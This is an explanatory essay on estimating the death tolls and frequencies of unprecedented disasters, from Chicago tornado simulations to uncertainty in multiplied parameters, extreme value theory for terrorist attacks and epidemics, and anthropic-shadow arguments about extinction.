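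The last column of the table uses a narrower tornado that Ashley and colleagues designed. They made it 67 km long and 1.4 km wide, the average for recent tornadoes of the strongest class, and gave it the pattern of damage seen in Joplin. They tried five tracks across the Chicago area. On the most populated one, about 206,000 people lived in the tornado's path, including 27,000 where the damage would be EF4 or EF5.

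| Fatality rate | Applied to | Bridge Creek simulation | Hybrid | Joplin-type tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, assumed by Wurman and colleagues | Residents of destroyed homes | 12,600 | 44,600 | 2,700 |
| 6.5%, Joplin | Residents of destroyed homes | 8,200 | 29,000 | 1,800 |
| 1.9%, critics' highest rate | Residents of destroyed homes | 2,400 | 8,500 | 520 |
| 0.8%, Joplin | Everyone in the path | 3,500 | 11,600 | 1,600 |
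| 0.6%, EF5 average from Fricker | Everyone in the path | 2,600 | 8,700 | 1,200 |
| 0.26%, Alabama outbreak from Cannon and colleagues | Everyone in the path | 1,100 | 3,800 | 540 |
| 0.1%, critics' lowest rate | Everyone in the path | 440 | 1,500 | 210 |

For the Bridge Creek simulation, the critics' rate of 1.9% of residents of destroyed homes and Fricker's rate of 0.6% of everyone in the path give nearly the same toll, about 2,500. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because the 1999 tornado contributed to both rates. Still, by either rate, the original estimate of 13,000 is about five times too high, rather than 100 times. Applying a rate to the wrong group would give a very different toll. Fricker's 0.6% would predict only about 760 deaths among residents of destroyed homes, and Joplin's 6.5% would predict 28,000 among everyone in the path.

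The two bottom rows are probably too low for a tornado this strong. The Alabama rate averages over a whole outbreak, including weaker tornadoes, and the 0.1% comes from a storm with unusually long warning. But Fricker found that tornadoes injure or kill about 1.6% of the people in their paths in urban communities and 3.2% in rural ones, perhaps because rural residents are older and live in poorer housing, so Chicago's rate might be lower than the national one. Its three-storey apartment buildings could raise it, and Joplin and Moore provide little evidence about buildings of that kind.

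Thousands of deaths remain possible at observed fatality rates. The Bridge Creek simulation gives between 2,400 and 8,200 deaths at the rates drawn from the strongest tornadoes, and even the narrower Joplin-type tornado could kill more than 1,000 people. Tens of thousands of deaths are much less plausible. On the standard track used by Wurman and colleagues, only three simulations (Mulhall, the hybrid and the hybrid with weaker winds) exceed 13,000 deaths at an observed rate, and only at the doubtful rate of 6.5%. The tornadoes in all three are far wider than any on record.

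### Whether history understates the danger

All of these rates come from places less dense than Chicago, and defenders of high estimates argue that the United States has not yet had its worst tornado. The growth of its cities supports this argument. Ashley and Strader found in *Recipe for Disaster* that the number of homes in the contiguous United States grew almost fivefold between 1950 and 2010. East of the Continental Divide, where nearly all the stronger tornadoes occur, cities and suburbs covered 0.58% of the developable land in 1950 and 2.62% in 2010. A tornado in the 1950s was much less likely to cross a dense neighbourhood than the same tornado would be today, though most tornadoes still miss such neighbourhoods. Ashley and Strader conclude that the country's tornado problem "has not reached full disaster potential".

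In *Observed and Projected Changes in United States Tornado Exposure*, Strader, Ashley and colleagues used simulation because the roughly 65 years of tornado data may not include the extremes. For each of four regions, they simulated 10,000 years of tornadoes rated EF2 or higher, placed them at random, and counted the homes in each path. They repeated the count with housing maps for each decade from 1940 to 2100, using projections for the later decades. In the mid-South, the number of homes hit in a median year rose about sixteenfold between 1940 and 2000. Across the four regions, the average yearly number could be 6 to 36 times greater in 2100 than in 1940. The simulated tornadoes are no more frequent or violent in later decades, so the whole increase comes from housing.

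This is good evidence that future tolls could exceed past ones, but much weaker evidence for the particular numbers for Chicago. Strader and colleagues count the homes a tornado touches, including those it barely damages, and do not estimate deaths. They also draw the length and strength of each simulated tornado from the historical record. Their 10,000 simulated years therefore include many more chances for a known kind of tornado to hit a city, but they are no evidence that anything like the hybrid could occur.

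More homes do not necessarily mean more deaths, either. Brooks and Doswell examined the time between days on which a single tornado killed ten or more people. These days became more frequent as the population grew until about 1925, then became rarer even though the population kept growing. Better forecasts, communications and buildings probably reduced the fatality rate faster than population growth increased the number of people exposed. It is uncertain whether this would hold for a direct hit on a dense city, because a warning helps people less if they have no basement or other shelter nearby.

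No recorded Chicago tornado is a good test of the estimate. The National Weather Service counted 202 tornadoes rated F2 or higher in its Chicago forecast area since 1880, which together killed 289 people. The deadliest killed 33 people in 1967 as it passed through Oak Lawn and the south side of the city, but it was only about 200 yards wide, less than a quarter as wide as the zone of destroyed homes in the Bridge Creek simulation. The area's only F5, in 1990, killed 29 people in and around Plainfield, Crest Hill and Joliet, well outside the dense districts that the simulated tornadoes cross.

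## What happens to uncertainty when assumed parameters are multiplied?

In a parameter chain, an error in one number changes the total in the same proportion. If the fatality rate in the Chicago model is five times too high and the swath of violent winds is three times too wide, the death toll is 15 times too high. If the rate is five times too high but the swath is a fifth of its true width, the errors cancel and the toll is correct by accident. The uncertainty of the total therefore depends on how far off each number could be and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

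### How errors combine

Suppose the engineers at the invented dam reach their 200 deaths with four parameters:

deaths = area flooded × people per km² × share who fail to leave × fatality rate among them

200 = 5 × 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.1

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the logarithm of the number of deaths is the sum of the logarithms of the four parameters. Tripling any one parameter adds log 3 to that sum.

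Suppose the engineers are 90% sure of each parameter to within a factor of 3 either way, so that the fatality rate, for instance, probably lies between 3.3% and 30%. Suppose also that each parameter has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, because all four parameters are unlikely to be too high at once. On the log scale, the squares of the spreads add up, so four equal spreads give a total spread √4 = 2 times as large as one of them. Twice log 3 is log 9, so the engineers can be 90% sure of the death toll to within a factor of 9 either way.

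If the four errors are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel at all, and the total spread is four times log 3, or log 81. The middle row of the table shows an intermediate case, where the logarithms of each pair of parameters have a correlation of 0.5.

| Errors in the four parameters | Factor either way | 90% interval for deaths | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 22 to 1,800 | 200 | 490 |
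| Partly correlated | 32 | 6 to 6,500 | 200 | 1,900 |
| All err together | 81 | 2.5 to 16,200 | 200 | 7,100 |

### Expected deaths and most likely deaths

The median is 200 in every row, but the mean is always higher. A toll nine times the median is 1,600 deaths above it, while a toll one-ninth of the median is only 178 below it, so the high tolls raise the mean. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. In the independent case, σ is about 1.34, so the mean is about 2.4 times the median.

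Expected deaths, meaning the average toll, would therefore be 490. But about three-quarters of failures would kill fewer people than that, and the most likely toll is about 34. About 11% of failures would kill more than 1,000 people, and these account for over half of the expected deaths.

An insurer who covers many dams needs the mean, because it determines the average payout. The median is more useful to a hospital manager who wants to know what a failure would probably look like. Multiplying four median guesses gives the median toll, so an engineer who reports the result as "expected deaths" understates the mean by more than half.

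### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula above works only for lognormal distributions, and real parameters often follow other distributions. In the dam example, the share of people who fail to leave cannot exceed 100%, but the lognormal distribution puts it above 100% nearly 1% of the time. Analysts usually handle such cases with Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with many random trials.

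The analyst first chooses a distribution for each parameter. A computer then draws one random value from each distribution and multiplies them, which gives the toll of one imaginary failure. Three such draws might look like this:

| Area flooded (km²) | People per km² | Share who fail to leave | Fatality rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,100 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 112 |
| 9 | 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 945 |
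| 2.5 | 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 53 |

The computer repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the results. The toll in the middle of the list is the median. Cutting off the lowest 5,000 and the highest 5,000 leaves the 90% interval. The share of results above 1,000 deaths estimates the chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

More draws make these figures steadier, but they don't make the chosen distributions more accurate. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked subscribers to an email list for risk analysts to multiply two numbers, one known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied said only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third wanted to use probabilities, and most of them proposed a Monte Carlo simulation in which every value within each range is equally likely.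 That simulation makes products near the middle look much more likely than products near the ends, although nothing in the problem supports this. Ferson thinks the plain range is the only reasonable answer for a risk analyst, because the simulation could make a dangerous extreme look rarer than it is.

### Single numbers in place of distributions

Many chains use a single best guess for each parameter instead of a distribution. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy holds many civilizations and the fact that nobody has seen any. The expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

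"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a simulation draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of the galaxies are empty. Both calculations give an average of 100 civilizations, but the median in the simulation is only about nine, and a few small factors are enough to leave a galaxy with none.

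Sandberg and colleagues chose a distribution for each factor in the real Drake equation to represent current scientific uncertainty. The mean number of civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 52%. Most of that chance comes from uncertainty about one factor, the rate at which life begins on suitable planets, to which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of being alone is still 41%. A critic who thinks the origin of life is better understood than that could reject the 52%. Sandberg and colleagues also tried a method that relies less on their own judgement, randomly recombining other researchers' published guesses for each factor. The chance of being alone was still substantial, at 30%.

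In disaster estimates, the same mistake can hide the chance of a very high death toll. A single figure of 200 deaths at the dam implies no chance of more than 1,000, whereas the distributions imply an 11% chance.

Some analysts try to allow for uncertainty by setting every parameter at its pessimistic end. At the dam, each parameter has a 5% chance of being more than three times the engineers' guess. Tripling all four gives 16,200 deaths, but if the errors are independent, the chance of a higher toll is about one in 2,000, not 5%. Setting all four at the optimistic end gives 2.5 deaths, which is just as extreme. The hybrid tornado in the Chicago study has a similar problem, since it combines the strongest winds on record with the largest core. Combining pessimistic assumptions in this way is accurate only if the parameters reach their extremes together.

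### Hidden dependence

Sometimes the parameters depend on each other. If the hypothetical dam broke at night, more people would fail to leave, and those who stayed would be more likely to die because they were asleep. The hour would raise two parameters at once, which widens the uncertainty in the death toll. Dependence can also reduce the uncertainty. A slow failure after days of heavy rain might flood a larger area but give people more time to get out.

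Engineers have overlooked such connections in systems they knew well. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The reactor's five emergency cooling systems were meant to be independent, but their electrical cables ran close together and the fire damaged all five. If each system had a one in 100 chance of being out of action, and the five were independent, the chance of losing all of them at once would be one in 10 billion. If there were also a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disabled all five, the chance of losing them all would be about 10 million times higher.

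Dependence between parameters can matter a great deal, even when only two are multiplied. Ferson multiplies a quantity with a median of 2 and a spread of about 10% by one with a median of 5 and a spread of about 20%. If they are independent, the product exceeds 14 about 6.5% of the time. If nobody knows how they are related, the figure could be anything from 0 to 25%. Ferson warns that running the simulation with every possible correlation generally misses part of this range, because correlation measures only one simple kind of dependence, and two quantities with zero correlation can still be related. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks analysts to discuss any moderate to strong dependencies between inputs and to account for them. Many analysts instead assume independence, sometimes without mentioning it, and it is the default in most of the software Ferson looked at.

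### Missing pathways

A simulation also leaves out anything its builder didn't think of. The Chicago model, for instance, counts no deaths in partly damaged homes. This has little effect on the high estimate, because even a 1% fatality rate in those homes would add only about 2,500 deaths to the hybrid's 45,000. Other omissions could matter much more, and people are bad at noticing them.

The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). College students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Two further groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. Every group was told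 that the branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Anyone who saw a shortened tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the results, to which the table adds a group of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

| Who saw a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they answered |
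|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other". Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths, but only 13 mechanics saw the full tree, so the comparison is rough. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

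*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a later experiment, tested three explanations for the low share people give to "other". The main one was availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and causes missing from the diagram don't come to mind easily. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to made the problem worse. People's views about what makes a fault tree credible did not explain the low share.

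The mechanics had years of experience with cars that wouldn't start but still gave too little weight to causes they must have known about. This result is discouraging for analysts of unprecedented disasters, who have no such experience to draw on.

### The dispute over long conjunctions

Some chains multiply the probabilities of several steps. For example, an attack might succeed only if the attacker gets the materials, builds the device and avoids the police. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, argues that long chains of this kind tend to give probabilities that are far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his argument and responds to it.

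Each step's probability should be conditional on the success of all the earlier steps, and Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how much those successes should change their estimates. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. If each stage has a 50% chance, the chance of passing all six is 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought. If the chances rise from 50% at the first stage to 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% at the later ones, the overall chance is about 20%.

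Yudkowsky also points out that a single chain of steps ignores any other routes to the same outcome, and that people avoid extreme probabilities. If each of ten steps is 99% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 90%, but someone who won't go above 90% for any step would get about 35%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that the probabilities in it were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that the alternative routes were too unlikely to matter. Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine fully how one's views would change after several surprising successes, and that an early version of the estimate gave too much weight to "other" failures. But Kaufman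 defends the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman says that multiplying these shares works much better than guessing the overall share directly.

Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability for the chain, so the fallacy lies in the numbers people supply and the routes they leave out. Kaufman notes that Yudkowsky offers only two examples, so it is unclear how often this happens. Kaufman's business example is an easy case, because companies can measure each step on thousands of customers, which nobody can do for an attack that has never happened.

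Breaking an event into parts can also push an estimate up. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when a diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. A disaster tends to look more likely when people list the ways it could happen, and less likely when they list the steps it requires. The argument about long conjunctions also doesn't imply that severity chains come out too low. The Chicago chain probably came out too high, largely because of its assumed 10% fatality rate.

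### What decomposition does well

Despite these problems, a chain shows which parameter matters most. Suppose the engineers at the dam know three of their parameters to within a factor of 1.2 and the fourth to within a factor of 10. Because the squares of the spreads add, the total is uncertain by a factor of 10.2. Knowing the first three exactly would reduce that only to 10, while narrowing the fourth to a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 3.1. An analyst can identify the most important parameter with a sensitivity analysis, which changes one parameter at a time and records how much the result moves. Under the EPA's principles, analysts use such an analysis to decide which factors need full distributions.

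*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons to break a risk into smaller steps. Smaller steps are also easier to estimate, and they show which safeguards would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn against splitting too far, because an expert who estimates a whole stage can allow for routes that nobody has written down, some of which a detailed model will miss. Experts who estimate separate steps may also have different events in mind. At the dam, one might picture a breach at night when estimating how many people fail to leave, and another might picture a breach at noon when estimating how many of those die. The product of their estimates would then describe neither breach. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when the choice of parts would add more error than a single overall judgement.

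A chain of parameters also helps people who disagree find out why. In the tornado dispute, the two sides' death tolls differed by a factor of about 100, and the reason isn't visible from the totals alone. Researchers can look for it by checking the fatality rate against casualty records and the width of the violent winds against damage surveys.

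## What can past disasters say about one larger than any of them?

An analyst without good figures for a parameter chain can use the record of past disasters instead. The record has no cases of an unprecedented disaster, but it shows how many years have passed without one, which limits how frequent such a disaster can be. It usually also includes many smaller disasters of the same kind, which give some idea of how quickly frequency falls as size increases.

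### Fifty quiet years

Suppose a country has kept records for 50 years and has never had an industrial explosion that killed more than 1,000 people. Statisticians can estimate the yearly probability of such an explosion from this record in several ways.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on *p*, the yearly chance of such an explosion, by the same reasoning as for Britain's decades without a catastrophic dam failure. If the years are independent, the chance of 50 quiet years is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, and setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 5.8%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit for *n* quiet years is close to 3/*n*, or 6% for 50 years.

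That is the highest plausible rate given the record, not a best estimate. Dividing zero explosions by 50 years gives a rate of zero, which would make the explosion impossible. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/52, or about 1.9% a year. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an event and one year, which gives 0.5/51, or about 1.0% a year.

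The two estimates differ because they start from different assumptions about *p*. Laplace's rule treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any data. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and near 100%, and because 50 quiet years rule out the high values, most of the remaining weight is close to zero. The rule of three needs no assumption about which rates are likely, so it can give a limit but not an estimate.

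More years without an explosion would lower both estimates, but the Laplace estimate would stay about twice the Jeffreys one. The choice matters for planning because the chance of at least one such explosion in the next 50 years is about 50% by Laplace's rule and 29% with the Jeffreys prior. Both starting assumptions are unrealistic, since they imply a 50% chance of an explosion in the first year of records. Someone who knows how the country stores its explosives could choose a better starting assumption.

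All three formulas also assume that *p* is the same every year, and they treat an explosion that kills 1,001 people the same as one that kills 100,000. To distinguish between them, the analyst needs data on smaller explosions.

### From smaller disasters to larger ones

The simplest way to extrapolate is with a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). Multiplying *x* by ten makes such an event 10^α times rarer, whatever the starting size.

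| α | An event ten times as large is | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times rarer | Finite |
| 1.4 | 25 times rarer | Finite |
| 1 | 10 times rarer | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 5 times rarer | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 3 times rarer | Infinite |

When α is 1, explosions that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people are ten times rarer than those that kill 1,000 to 10,000, but each kills ten times as many people. Both groups therefore add the same amount to the average toll, as does every larger group, so the average is infinite. When α is below 1, each group adds more than the one before. Any real list of disasters has a finite average, but it never stabilises. It jumps with each new record-breaking event, and until then it is usually too low.

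Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect regular tails. For a large class of distributions, the events above a high threshold approximately follow one formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that such an event exceeds the threshold by at least *y* is (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the chance falls exponentially, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible event. An analyst can therefore ignore the small events and fit only the tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) describes how Dutch engineers used the theory to decide how high to build sea dykes.

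The threshold is hard to choose because raising it excludes small events that follow a different pattern and distort the fit, but also leaves less data.

### Terrorist attacks the size of September 11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in a database of 13,274 fatal terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether the smaller attacks gave any reason to expect one so large.

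They removed September 11 from the data and drew a random sample from the remaining attacks. They then fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in the sample and used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They repeated these steps 10,000 times for each type of curve. With a power law for attacks that killed ten or more people, α was about 1.4, and each attack had a 27 in a million chance of being that deadly. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of attacks that deadly is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 30%.

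| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |

Statistical tests did not show which type of curve fitted best, so the estimates of the probability still differ by a factor of three. But even the lowest, 11%, is far too high to call September 11 a freak event. Clauset and Woodard got a similar answer from data that stopped in 1998, so the result doesn't depend on the violence that followed the attacks.

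The forecasts for 2012–2021 depended heavily on how many deadly attacks there would be each year. With 400 a year, the three types of curve gave a 4–12% chance of another attack at least as deadly. With 2,000 a year, roughly the level of 2007, the chance was 19–46%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. The tail of the curve doesn't indicate how many attacks to expect each year. That number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

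The method treats all attacks as independent draws from one unchanging worldwide process. Other statisticians questioned this when the paper came out, according to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013). Clauset and Woodard agree that the process will probably change in the long term. They argue that local causes may roughly average out across the world, and that the share of attacks killing at least ten people stayed at about 8% even as the number of attacks rose sharply. This reasonably supports using one curve over a decade or so, but it is weaker support for extending the curve to 2,749 deaths when the deadliest attack left in the data killed about 500.

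### Epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 with known durations and death tolls, they calculated intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. A generalized Pareto distribution with a tail exponent α of about 0.71 fitted these intensities well across almost four orders of magnitude. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times rarer.

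They kept this curve fixed but let the number of epidemics per year vary. The 1918–1920 influenza pandemic killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year, equivalent to around 46 million deaths a year in today's population. About 0.35% of epidemics are at least that intense, according to the fitted curve. Such an epidemic would occur every 181 years on average at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and every 879 years (95% interval 730 to 1,081) at the 2000–2019 rate. If new diseases emerged three times as often as in 2000–2019, the average interval would be about 292 years.

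These are the corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally estimated the present interval between such pandemics at 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) appeared a year and a half later. The new estimate is far outside the old range. That range covered errors in the historical records but not in the analysis, because the researchers had calculated it by randomly changing the historical figures by up to 50%.

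The correction also lowered the lifetime chance from 38% to 17% for a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other measures. The paper's summary box still has the 38% figure. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* gives a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic similar in impact to COVID-19, but the corrected interval of 129 years implies about 0.8%.

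Cirillo and Taleb used death tolls instead of intensities, for 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 but the average was 4.9 million, and the Black Death alone accounts for nearly two-fifths of all the deaths. They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.62, which makes α about 0.62 and the average infinite. The standard error of ξ was 0.52, so within two standard errors either side, an epidemic ten times as large could be anywhere from about two to about 50 times rarer. At about 50 times rarer, the average would be finite. Cirillo and Taleb accept that more data might lead to a finite average, but think an infinite one is more likely.

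Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, to the same 72 epidemics. Epidemics simulated from this distribution gave almost exactly the same results as the real ones on the tests that had suggested an infinite average. A power law fitted about as well only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. The tests cannot distinguish the two distributions with 72 events.

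The two sides are closer in practice than "finite" and "infinite" suggest. Corral's curve makes an epidemic with ten times the Black Death's toll between six and seven times rarer than one of the Black Death's size, while Cirillo and Taleb's exponent makes it about four times rarer. Ten times the Black Death's toll would be about 1.4 billion deaths, so the curves have little room to separate further before the toll reaches everyone alive.

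### Catastrophes that killed 1% of humanity

Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* makes a broader count by combining Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. Eleven of these have happened since 1500, a base rate of about 2% a year.

Steinhardt used a power law with α at about 1 to estimate the frequency of worse events. Under it, a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would be ten times rarer than one that killed 1%, with a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. This is an extrapolation, because the deadliest event since 1500, the Second World War, killed only 3.1%. The annual figure happens to be close to the 0.19% that Laplace's rule gives after about 520 years without a catastrophe of this size. The rule of three puts the upper limit at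 0.6%.

The extrapolation depends on two very old events, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%). As a rough check, a standard maximum-likelihood fit to all 17 percentages gives an α of about 1.4, which would make a 10% catastrophe 23 times rarer than a 1% one. The same fit to the 11 events since 1500 gives an α of about 2.7, which would make it more than 450 times rarer and the yearly chance around 0.005% instead of 0.2%. Eleven events are too few to justify such a low number, but they also provide almost no support for the higher one.

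### Old records and changed conditions

Leaving out the older events would discard the best evidence that such large catastrophes are possible, but including them biases the estimate, because chroniclers were more likely to record a great plague than a minor one. Cirillo and Taleb's list has only 11 epidemics from its first 1,800 years or so, including the two deadliest, and 61 from the five and a half centuries since. The missing small epidemics make large ones look like a bigger share of the total, which lowers the estimate of α. Steinhardt suspects a similar bias, because even famines seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s.

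The recorded death tolls are also very uncertain. For the Plague of Justinian, Cirillo and Taleb use 62.5 million, the midpoint of a range from 25 to 100 million, while Steinhardt uses 39 million. Cirillo and Taleb tested whether such errors affect their estimate of ξ by creating 10,000 copies of their data in which each toll varied by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed at random. The estimate consistently stayed above 1. This is a good test of random errors, but 20% is small compared with the disagreement about Justinian's plague, and the epidemics missing from history are not a random selection. The threshold of 200,000 deaths is a better safeguard against missing epidemics, because fewer of that size would have escaped notice.

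Even a perfect record of past disasters would describe conditions different from today's. The Antonine plague of 165–180 killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of humanity, and the same share today would be about 283 million. Cirillo and Taleb get similar results whether or not they rescale death tolls in this way, but rescaling doesn't account for antibiotics or air travel. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so their curve describes diseases that medicine could do little about. Famines show how much conditions can change. Steinhardt counts nine that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second.

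New technology could also make disasters larger. Steinhardt argues that technology in general doesn't justify an estimate far above the base rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. A technology that resembles past causes of catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen that spreads by copying itself, would be a better reason. Steinhardt's general argument seems right for an average invention, but harmless inventions are poor evidence about the few that could kill on a much larger scale.

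### Choosing the reference class

Like the invented dam, September 11 belongs to several reference classes, including terrorist attacks, international attacks and attacks on rich countries. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of an attack that deadly, between 1968 and 2007, for several such classes:

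| Attacks used | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, with a single power law | 30–35% | 18–67% |
| International only (12% of the data) | 48% | 31–61% |
| In economically developed countries only (5% of the data) | 23% | 4–50% |
| All, with a separate curve for each type of weapon | 56% | 34–84% |

The first two rows can't both be right. All attacks include the international ones, so the chance for all attacks must be at least as high as the chance for international attacks alone. The rows disagree because the single curve for all attacks averages over many domestic attacks, which have a thinner tail. A narrower class avoids this averaging but leaves fewer attacks to fit, which is why the interval for developed countries is wide. Every class here supports the conclusion that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. The choice of class would matter more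 to an insurer, who would charge about two and a half times as much at 56% as at 23%.

### Limits to the tail

A power law never reaches zero, so it gives some probability to an epidemic that kills more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore cap the toll at the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020. They stretch the death tolls so that one near the cap becomes extremely large, while those far below it barely change. They then fit the tail to the stretched data, where no cap applies, and convert the result back. This makes the average finite and leaves the estimated chances of ordinary epidemics almost the same.

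The position of such a cap has to come from outside the data. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the largest recorded epidemic is so far below the world's population that a capped tail and an endless one look identical. The cap's position can matter a lot. With α at 0.62, a cap ten times lower would reduce the average toll by a factor of about 2.4. The world's population is an obvious cap for a disease, but the cap for a terrorist attack or an industrial accident is much less clear. A tornado's toll can't exceed the number of people in its path, which in Chicago is far above any toll on record.

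### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The historical record cannot include human extinction, because no humans would have survived to study it. *Anthropic Shadow*, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), argues that analysts therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Suppose intelligent life is evolving on 1,000 planets, a huge eruption strikes 400 of them, and life survives on only 100 of those. Observers eventually evolve on 700 planets, of which 100 have had an eruption. If they estimated the chance of an eruption from the records of those 700 planets, they would get about 14%, although the true chance was 40%.

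The effect is small for disasters like the ones in the previous datasets, since almost everyone survived them, but it could matter for extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. With a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three again, with an upper limit of one in 67,000 a year. They instead chose cut-offs of 10%, which gives a limit of one in 87,000 a year, and one in a million, which gives one in 14,000, a rate they consider almost certainly too high.

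They then tested whether observer selection could undermine these limits. In one model, humans become able to study their own past through a single chance event, such as a mutation that made language possible. However rare that event is, the limits change by less than a factor of two. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few species that became observers would have done so very early and would find only about 1,000 years of history behind them. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

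The argument fails if becoming an observer takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long record whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, because biological and cultural change almost always involves some chance. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the fact that we can't observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record at all.

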